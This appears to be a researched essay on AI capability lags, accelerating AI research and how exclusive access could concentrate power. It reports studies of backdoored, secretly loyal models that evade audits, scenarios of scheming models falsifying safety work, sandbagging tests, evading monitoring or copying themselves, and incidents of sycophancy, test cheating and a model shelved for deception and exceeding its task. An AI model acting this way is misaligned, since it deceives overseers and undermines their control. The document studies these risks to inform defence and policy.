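| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Computer security | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Computer security | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
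| AISI | Computer security, Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 | Late 2026 | about 5 months |

The lag in security seems to have shortened after 2025 and then stayed about the same. The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because private testers use outside hosting services, which sometimes run open models badly. The newsletter Interconnects also criticizes standard tests for putting every model in the same simple setup, although developers train models to work with particular coding tools.

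A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for security work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with AISI's figure of a four to seven month lag, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched came before an unusually large jump in April.

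An attacker also does not always need the best model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser by studying repairs that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 per attack. In a case like this, the attacker can locate the flaw from the repair, and the useful buffer is only the time it takes users to get the update.

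### The gap between leading companies and the delay before release

Open-weight models affect how long the public goes without an ability. Whether one company can dominate the others depends more on its lead over its closest rival, which has been short. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years.

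The autumn figures are consistent with this. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, eight points above Gemini 4 Argon (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue). Early in the year, the gap between open and closed models was also eight points, which corresponded to about four months. If progress has sped up since then, eight points now correspond to less time.

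One release can change these gaps abruptly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis by a forecaster, uses Anthropic's chart to estimate that the score rose about eight points in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, but the second figure is based mostly on a single model.

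These comparisons all use release dates, so they miss the time when a developer has a model but the public does not. Outsiders usually learn the length of this delay only if the company discloses it, but they can work out a minimum for Mythos. Partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement, and the public waited another nine weeks after it. The public was therefore at least about three months behind the partners, and further behind Anthropic's own staff. Access to the unrestricted abilities was limited for about eight months, counting from the partners' first use to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, compared with the five months in the table.

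### How much of AI research AI already does

A lead of a few months becomes more dangerous if the leader can use its AI to speed up its own research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish three things: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also gave Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March.

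Anthropic made this estimate by having its own models rate the work. "Led" means that Claude completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Rating errors are unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise, but the exact figure calls for some caution because the models were rating the contribution of models like themselves.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time it used to, so it would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still need time to supervise.

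Other measures of AI's contribution have similar problems. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, gave reasons why the amount of code they write may exaggerate their progress. AI code can be wordier than human code. Researchers may also write a lot of code they would not have bothered with before, perhaps more than 20 times as fast but only 5% to 20% as valuable, and some may do so just because they enjoy it. At the time of Mythos, Anthropic put the overall acceleration of its research at "well short of" a factor of two. The note gives a rough guess that overall progress would double once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which could happen within a year or so. Progress would rise less than productivity because research also needs computing power, which more productive researchers do not create.

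METR then worked inside the company from August to October, with access to internal data, staff and test scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast. This is the best outside evidence, but other people can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. The report also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

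### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

Cotra's main worry is that accelerating research would widen the leader's advantage. A simple calculation illustrates the effect. If a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months later, the gap between them is the progress the leader has made in the last L months. At normal speed, a 4-month lead equals 4 months of ordinary progress. If the leader has been moving at ten times normal speed throughout those 4 months, the same lead equals 40 months of ordinary progress, roughly the difference between the AI of mid-2023 and the AI of late 2026.

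The result depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted. If the leader moved at normal speed for three months and then at ten times that speed for only one month, the gap is 3 + 10 = 13 months.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues think research could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known critics of the companies' pace. The paper considers only improvements in software, with the stock of chips held roughly constant.

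Their argument depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Better AI has the effect of enlarging the research workforce, but further discoveries also become harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the growing difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues rely on earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research.

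With the average of those estimates, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, and nine doublings take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

On this path, progress reaches ten times its normal speed only at the end, so a 4-month lead at that point would equal about 20 months of ordinary progress. This is half the simple estimate but still a very large gap, and it would keep growing as long as the acceleration continued.

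I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1, which would mean no explosion. The data come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, so some progress that looks like better software may be due to more chips. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Nobody has fully automated AI research yet. Chan and colleagues think that AI could complete projects lasting several months by mid-2028 if recent trends continue, which would still fall short of full automation.

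### Less time to adapt

An intelligence explosion would shorten Toner's buffer in a way that would not show up in the lag figures. If open-weight models stayed four months behind while the leaders moved ten times as fast, defenders would still have four months, but in that time they would have to prepare for changes that used to take more than three years.

AI could also speed up the preparations, but more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues note that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, attack and defence could in principle both move at the speed of AI. Glasswing suggests that defence is slower in practice, since maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as AI found them.

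### What would limit a lead

Some of the same physical and human delays would slow the leader down. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a company cannot learn everything about a new model until it has trained it. Limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether they do. In biology and other fields outside computing, AI also has to wait for slow and expensive real-world tests.

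The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people's ability to review it became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work still takes as long as before, research can never become more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. Anthropic could remove this limit by letting AI review the code too, but people would then have less oversight when they most need it.

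The main reason to expect a lead to shrink is that AI capabilities have spread quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer trail the best models by a year or less. Open-weight models also kept up reasonably well through spring 2026, when AISI saw some of the largest gains in security ability since it began testing.

This evidence comes from a world in which companies release most of their best models. Rivals can study a released model and sometimes train on its answers, but they would learn much less from a model that its developer kept for internal use. Research has also become perhaps twice as fast so far, and a follower that can keep up with that may not keep up with a tenfold speedup. Some followers also have less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about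 10% to China. A Chinese company that learned all of an American rival's methods could still have far fewer computers to run its AI researchers on.

Ordinary leads probably will not last, but a lead that one company gains in secret during a rapid acceleration might. The 2026 lag figures are a good guide to how long ordinary leads last, but a poor guide to how long a secret lead of this kind would last.

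### When the danger peaks

The length of a period of exclusive access matters most if that period coincides with the most dangerous stage of AI development. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a catastrophic risk researcher, analyzes this danger using the "safety tax", which is how much developers must invest in safety, compared with capabilities, to stay safe at a given level of AI. He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

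He expects a low tax at first because an AI about as clever as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. It would struggle to build up independent power or to set up a rival research company, which would need an enormous number of computers. It could try to influence its developer from within, but the developer would have far more power and would be looking for signs of this.

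He expects that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, people and earlier AI systems will have worked out how to build minds that are safe by design. They would have had a lot of practice, and the dangers would be clear enough to make safety agreements easier to reach.

In between, AI is strong enough to be very dangerous, and it may automate capabilities research much more than safety research. Capabilities research has clear measures of success, so companies may automate it first. Safety research may need more judgement about questions that no test can settle. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, developers have to spend a much larger share of their effort on safety for it to keep pace with capabilities.

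Cotton-Barratt offers this tentatively, and its last stage seems the weakest. AI has improved fastest where there are right answers to train on, so it may not develop good judgement about safety in time without a special effort. Chan and colleagues mention an AI system that found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. That is encouraging, but the problem had a numerical score, so it is the kind of safety research that Cotton-Barratt would expect to be easy to automate.

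The safety tax also covers only danger from the AI systems themselves. People who want to seize power may need only many obedient AI workers of ordinary human ability, so the danger of power concentration could peak earlier.

Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* also places the greatest danger between human-level AI and superintelligence, but for political reasons. Large job losses could push voters towards drastic policies. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind, or even attack before a rival becomes too strong. Governments would have to make their most important decisions about AI under these conditions, with officials who may barely understand it. Leicht expects the period to last for years and admits that the argument does not apply to a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, one company or state might be far ahead before most governments noticed that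 the dangerous period had begun.

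## How could a small group turn exclusive access into lasting power?

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay for it all, and any of these people can refuse. If a small group had exclusive access to AI that could do these people's work, it would no longer need many others to cooperate.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped end Nixon's presidency. Davidson and colleagues cite this as an example of a check that exists everywhere, since even dictators depend on people who can say no. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, which is a large part of why mature democracies rarely have them.

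A small group can carry out a coup if no one else intervenes, but ruling afterwards takes far more people. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Between 1950 and 2010 there were over 200 successful coups, mostly in countries that mixed democracy and autocracy.

Dictators also have trouble finding good staff. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who wins wars is also well placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. AI could give them staff that are both competent and obedient. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated, and that she likes this because nobody can arrest them. AI anchors also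 cannot protest on air, as a Russian television employee did in 2022 by running onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

Workers have a similar kind of power. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if machines can replace labour, power moves from workers to the owners of machines, and far fewer people own machines than can work. The world is still far from extreme concentration of economic power. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

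None of this works until AI can do the jobs. Davidson and colleagues assume expert-level systems that could also control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Such systems do not exist yet, but they may not be far off. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen in a November interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

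Christiano was mainly discussing AI that people fail to control, but the same abilities would be useful to anyone who did control it. Davidson and colleagues point out that the danger of a superhuman AI seizing power for the small group that controls it is similar to the danger of a misaligned one seizing power for itself.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

The simplest way for a leader to remove the check is to openly replace staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. They do not expect this to happen by default, because lawmakers, journalists and the developers' own staff will press for systems that obey the law. They think it could happen anyway, partly because leaders have real authority, and even leaders with no plans to seize power like obedient staff.

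It is also hard to say what a loyal but lawful system should do when loyalty and the law conflict. Suppose an army buys robots that developers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. Nobody would notice the gap in ordinary times, but in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what is legal, the robots might follow the president. A leader with a better AI adviser could also look for a legal argument that the robots would accept and a human officer would reject. A war or a pandemic could lead governments to deploy such systems before anyone had resolved these problems.

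Singular loyalty matters for a coup only if governments and armies rely heavily on AI. Some politicians want them to. Gunitsky reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years, and that a Russian minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials. But politicians often promise more automation than they deliver, and government staff may resist it. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, but local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

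Gunitsky's main objection, which he developed with the security expert Bruce Schneier, is that automation doesn't free a ruler from depending on other people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing it honestly. They could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler knowing. He compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who came to decide who ruled. The Russian government seems to have understood how much it needs such people. After many of them left in 2022, it gave technology workers cheap mortgages and exempted them from mobilisation.

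This is a good objection to the idea of automated dictatorship in the next few years. It weakens as AI does more of the engineering, and Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of its research and development. Gunitsky limits his claim to the foreseeable future and mentions an AI researcher who thinks the systems will soon run themselves. Even if a ruler still needed twenty engineers, very few people would control the country.

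He also notes that most autocracies cannot build frontier AI and have to rent it from abroad. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the Emirates' largest AI data centre, and the June export controls showed how quickly Washington can cut off a foreign customer. So a ruler who wants AI that obeys nobody else probably needs a leading developer at home, which for now means in the United States or perhaps China.

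AI can help the ruler's opponents too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI has become a tool of repression but argues that it also helps citizens to organise and expose corruption. Citizens would be in a much weaker position, however, if they had only last year's public model while the government had exclusive access to something far better.

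### Would the models refuse?

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused, perhaps the AI could refuse instead. Anthropic's policies forbid helping with illegitimate concentrations of power, and OpenAI's forbid eroding civic participation. Researchers have started to test how models respond to requests for such help.

*PowerBench* (October 2026) measures how much a model helps a user who wants to shift power. It varies the user's nationality, the language, the people affected by the request, and whether the user is a person or an AI agent. A model that refuses some would-be rulers but helps others is not a neutral check on power, and could make things worse. There is some evidence of such uneven treatment. Piedrahita and colleagues, whose work *PowerBench* cites, found that eight models generally favoured democratic values and leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian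 figures when prompted in Mandarin. The American models shifted in this way too.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026) tests ten models (four American, four Chinese and two older open-weight ones) on 96 requests, twelve in each of eight categories that include military coups, election manipulation and the suppression of opponents. It uses another 144 requests in English, Chinese and French to test whether the models still refuse when somebody rewords a request to get around a refusal. The French versions are a control. If a model refuses less often in Chinese than in English, the French results help show whether the cause is specific to Chinese or is weaker training in every language other than English.

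Tests like these mainly show what the public can do with a model. Davidson and colleagues note that developers' staff also have "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse requests, and a chief executive could ask for one. A model may also be unable to tell from its part of the work that it is helping with a coup. For example, writing control software for a drone is ordinary defence work, even if the person who ordered it plans to use the drone to seize power.

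### Secret loyalties

A leader who cannot get openly loyal AI might secretly build loyalty into an AI system. An AI system with a secret loyalty works normally for its users but advances one person's interests when it can. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading developer is most likely to arrange this, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could also try.

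In one scenario, an executive at an AI company has AI systems do nearly all of the company's research, then instructs them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and an army eventually buys one of them. The army's own checks might come too late, because the systems that designed its robots would already be loyal to the executive.

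Secretly making an AI model loyal to a small group requires an AI workforce that can do the job without human help. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without coworkers noticing, because it would take so much technical work. Auditors must also miss the loyalty, which they might if their own AI is much weaker than the developer's or if the developer doesn't let them see the training data.

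In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report the first attempt to build secretly loyal models and test whether auditors can catch them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In all other conversations it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

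The training data included many counterexamples, in which the model refused because the user did not hold such views or because a different politician would benefit. These made the loyalty very specific. In new conversations that should have triggered it, the loyal behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in all three model sizes, compared with at most 2.5% when the user lacked the extreme views and at most 1% for other politicians. A version trained without the counterexamples showed the behaviour in 19% of the conversations about other politicians.

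Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, without access to their training data or internal workings. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer, and varied how much the auditor knew.

| What the auditor knew | How often the five techniques exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
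| Also which users trigger the loyalty | 0% |
| Which politician benefits, but not which users trigger it | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The zeros cover 3,150 responses, so they are not just bad luck. Petri, an automated auditing tool, did not do much better. Even when the auditor knew everything, Petri could not cleanly separate the loyal models from ordinary ones, because the ordinary ones also gave some answers that looked loyal.

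Checking the training data worked much better. The researchers asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate random samples of the data for anything concerning. It picked out examples of the loyal behaviour even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell. The loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant conversations when the harmful examples made up only about 3% of the data.

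These results are worrying for outside auditors, but the models had learned only one kind of response to one kind of user. Davidson and colleagues fear systems that would find their own ways to help whoever they are loyal to. The Qwen models are also small and old. A more capable model might hide its loyalty better, but it might also be harder to corrupt, and auditors would have better tools. Lamerton and Roger mention earlier work in which auditors who could examine a model's internals found hidden objectives.

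The check that worked also depends on an honest person having the complete training data. An outside attacker who slipped examples into that data would run a real risk of being caught, but the risk would be much smaller for a chief executive who decides what the auditors see.

### What exclusive access adds

AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to a small group are most dangerous after governments and armies have adopted AI widely. Even without wide adoption, exclusive access to advanced AI could be enough for a small group to gain lasting power. A group with the only AI that is superhuman at strategy, hacking and propaganda could use conventional political methods much better than its opponents.

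Restricting a model to a few companies does not yet give a small group exclusive access, because many employees inside those companies use it. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of people with access to fall, partly for security reasons and partly because automation would mean that so many researchers no longer needed it. The few who still had access could then hide how capable their systems were, for instance by having a model loyal to them deliberately do badly on tests.

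A small group could gain lasting power by using an exclusive AI capability before rivals catch up, which usually happens within months, as the open-weight releases of 2026 showed. If a president used a six-month lead to win an election unfairly, replace the judges and put loyal AI systems in charge of the police, a rival company's later release of an equally good model would not undo any of it. A government could also extend its lead by merging the country's AI companies into one project, which Davidson and colleagues think could put it ahead by many years.

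If everyone had the same AI abilities, groups could keep one another in check, which is the main reason to welcome wide access. But wide access also lets smaller groups cause disruption. A few dozen people with a strong hacking model could not run a country, but they might shut down its communications on the night of a disputed election. Past coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene in time, and the confusion would make intervening harder. It could also give a leader an excuse to claim emergency powers.

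### How the dangers reinforce one another

Davidson and colleagues imagine an American AI project in 2030 whose director, Nathan Reeves, replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. This looks like a sensible way to speed up the work. Later he starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the loyalty, and the army installs the systems. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House.

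In this story, open loyalty makes secret loyalty possible because no human researcher is left to object, and exclusive access then helps to hide the secret loyalty. Secret loyalty could also create exclusive access. Secretly loyal systems could work badly for everyone except their master, and even give his opponents bad advice, so that he would in effect have exclusive access to their real abilities. Because these steps affect one another, it would be a mistake to estimate the chance of each separately and multiply the results.

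Reeves also did not set out to become a dictator. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters begin with more modest aims, and some may sincerely believe that a catastrophe will follow if they don't take control.

### Does a coup need an army?

Most of the routes that Davidson and colleagues describe for overthrowing a government with robots do not involve building an army, which takes years and is hard to hide. Once a country has automated much of its military, someone could take control of those forces through a flawed chain of command, a secret loyalty or a successful hack. Hacking would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the equipment, since the same flaws might then appear throughout.

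In the remaining route, a company or official builds a new force in secret. AI could do more weapons research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could then make the weapons without any workers who might talk. A company might also build a large, legal robot industry and convert it to military use only when the government tried to break it up. This route seems the least likely in the next few years, because faster research would not speed up the construction of mines, power stations and factories by as much, and robots still fail at most household tasks.

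A head of government may be able to gain lasting power without robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use all of them against opponents. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing a few AI companies might also have little reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments that depend on oil revenue.

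Whichever route the new rulers took, AI could make them much more secure than past dictators were. Strikes would achieve little if AI did the work. The rulers could even replace their allies, and leave AI systems to pursue their aims after they died. Other countries might still stop them from ruling forever. But if the coup took place in the country leading in AI, that country might be able to dominate the rest. Davidson and colleagues think a coup in the leading country could be the best strategy for someone who wanted to take over the world.

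### Depending on one company for protection

A company might become very powerful without attempting a coup. Cotra compares AI to cars. Police need cars once criminals have them, and governments will need AI to defend against criminals and foreign armies that have it. People already need AI to find software flaws before attackers' AI does, and they could come to need it against fraud, propaganda and drones too.

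Governments can currently choose among several AI suppliers of similar quality. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, its own AI might be the only one good enough to defend against it. Cotra imagines people having only Claude to defend them against Claude. If the company had secretly trained its AI to obey the chief executive, the police and the army would be relying on a system that the executive could turn against them. If the company kept the AI to itself, it could develop weapons that the army could not counter.

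Davidson and colleagues question the common view that states can stop companies because they have courts, police and soldiers. Antitrust cases take years, a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company has not behaved anti-competitively, and delaying a government is generally easier than making it act. During a rapid acceleration, a one-year delay might be enough for a company to gain lasting power.

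But governments have faster tools than antitrust law, as the export controls in June showed. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies and then decide what their AI should value. That would solve the problem Cotra describes, but it would give the same power to the president.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

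The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) was an early test of whether a company can refuse a government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

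On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. This label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

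Anthropic's two prohibitions covered the uses most relevant to the dangers in this section. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse an order, and mass surveillance helps a ruler find opponents. The department's demand for "any lawful use" also resembles the example of AI that follows any legal instruction, which causes problems when the law is unclear. The department may well have had ordinary military reasons for the demand, and there is a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should set limits on the army.

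Two courts reached quite different conclusions. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation unlawful retaliation, and Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found it punished the company for publicly criticising the administration. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the ruling let the department choose another supplier, but not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid its contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

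On 25 September, in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic was considering its options. The ruling could have effects well beyond the department. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

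A company can refuse a government and survive. Anthropic kept its limits and went public in November. But its refusal only limited what the government could do with Claude. Like Nixon, the department could look for someone else to do the job, so such a refusal is a real check only if every capable supplier also refuses.

The dispute is also evidence that AI companies are not yet too powerful to control. The department decided to remove a leading company's product within six months because of a disagreement over a contract term. It could do this because other companies had models of similar quality. In the situation that Cotra describes, removing Claude would leave the army without a defence against Claude, and the secretary of war would be in a much weaker position to give Amodei a deadline.

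### A 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a researcher who writes as nonplus, gives the most detailed recent estimate of these risks. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend.

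Presidents, prime ministers and dictators pose most of this danger. In one of the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader works with a top AI company to take control. Company leaders account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could anticipate the danger and has the means to stop it.

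The events of 2026 fit this ranking fairly well. The government twice showed that it could act against a leading developer, and no developer showed comparable power over the government. But in both cases the two sides were in conflict. If a president and a chief executive wanted the same thing, neither would be much of a check on the other, and the president could use the state's powers against the company's rivals.

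The figure of 23% is much less certain than it looks. The author gives wide ranges and says that they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can make someone's opinions more consistent, but it can't add new evidence. The post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the work of Davidson and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent.

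The assumptions also matter a lot. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance of superintelligence arriving this century, and a 70% chance of alignment being solved if it does, would put the chance of all three things happening at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.23, or about 11%.

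## What else can go wrong while a few actors hold the strongest systems?

The 23% estimate is based on the assumption that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. If it doesn't, a company with exclusive access could lose control of its AI before anyone outside the company knew it existed. Somebody could also steal the AI, or a rival country could attack the project for fear of what it might produce. Secrecy and a large lead tend to make all these dangers worse.

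### Loss of control inside a closed project

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally at first, and never to release some of them. Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They expect this for two reasons. AI researchers are a company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Selling a model also shows rivals what it can do.

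A particular concern is scheming, in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a company unknowingly trains such a model and puts it to work on AI research, giving it access to code, computers and the training of its successors. The model behaves well when it expects somebody to check, and otherwise works towards its own aims.

If the model were public, many outsiders could notice odd behavior. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, describes two failures in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. Brundage blames these failures on haste, but they also suggest that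 companies learn a lot about a model after they release it. A secret model has no outside users, and as AI replaces researchers, fewer insiders are left who might notice a problem.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is no public evidence on whether companies guard their internal models less carefully than their public ones. This lack of evidence is a reason to investigate, because outsiders would probably not hear about a failure until it was serious.

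### How one model's flaws reach the next

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated research could go wrong. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers from leading Chinese universities and Western safety organisations. They broadly agreed on the dangers, which is encouraging given how little their governments cooperate.

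Once AI does most of the research, a model with bad aims has several ways to protect them. If it writes training data for its successor, it can include examples that teach the successor the same aims. If it runs safety experiments, it can falsify the results or add bugs that delay the work. Developers also use AI models to judge whether other models behave well, and a judge with bad aims could fail to report what it finds.

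An AI agent could also misuse the computers a company gives it for experiments. It might study how to evade the company's monitoring, or how to copy itself to machines elsewhere. In a worse case, it would tamper with the servers so that the company no longer knew what they were running. Clymer and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme while hiding its code from Iranian scientists.

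Models can pass on flaws to their successors without scheming. A model that has learned to favor passing tests over solving problems may well write tests that reward the same habit. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and that all later generations inherit. After nine generations, the chance that the newest model has such a flaw is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. The real chance per generation would probably rise over time, because faster research leaves people less time to check each one.

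Checking the training data was the most effective audit against secret loyalties. It would be much less useful if the AI checking the data had the same flaw as the AI that wrote it.

Clymer and colleagues wanted basic safeguards in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research. They define this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by dismissing half of its researchers and engineers. Anthropic may be near this point or already past it, because giving up the agents would undo the rough doubling in speed that METR found on well-specified tasks, while dismissing half the staff would at most halve the speed. Clymer and colleagues say most of the safeguards need over two years of preparation, so a company that started when their paper came out would not finish before 2027.

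Governments were poorly placed to intervene. According to Clymer and colleagues, in 2025 the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release and could not track those that companies used internally. Anthropic has since promised US government testers early access to some models, and it let METR work inside the company, but these arrangements depend on the company's cooperation.

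### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and on another of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

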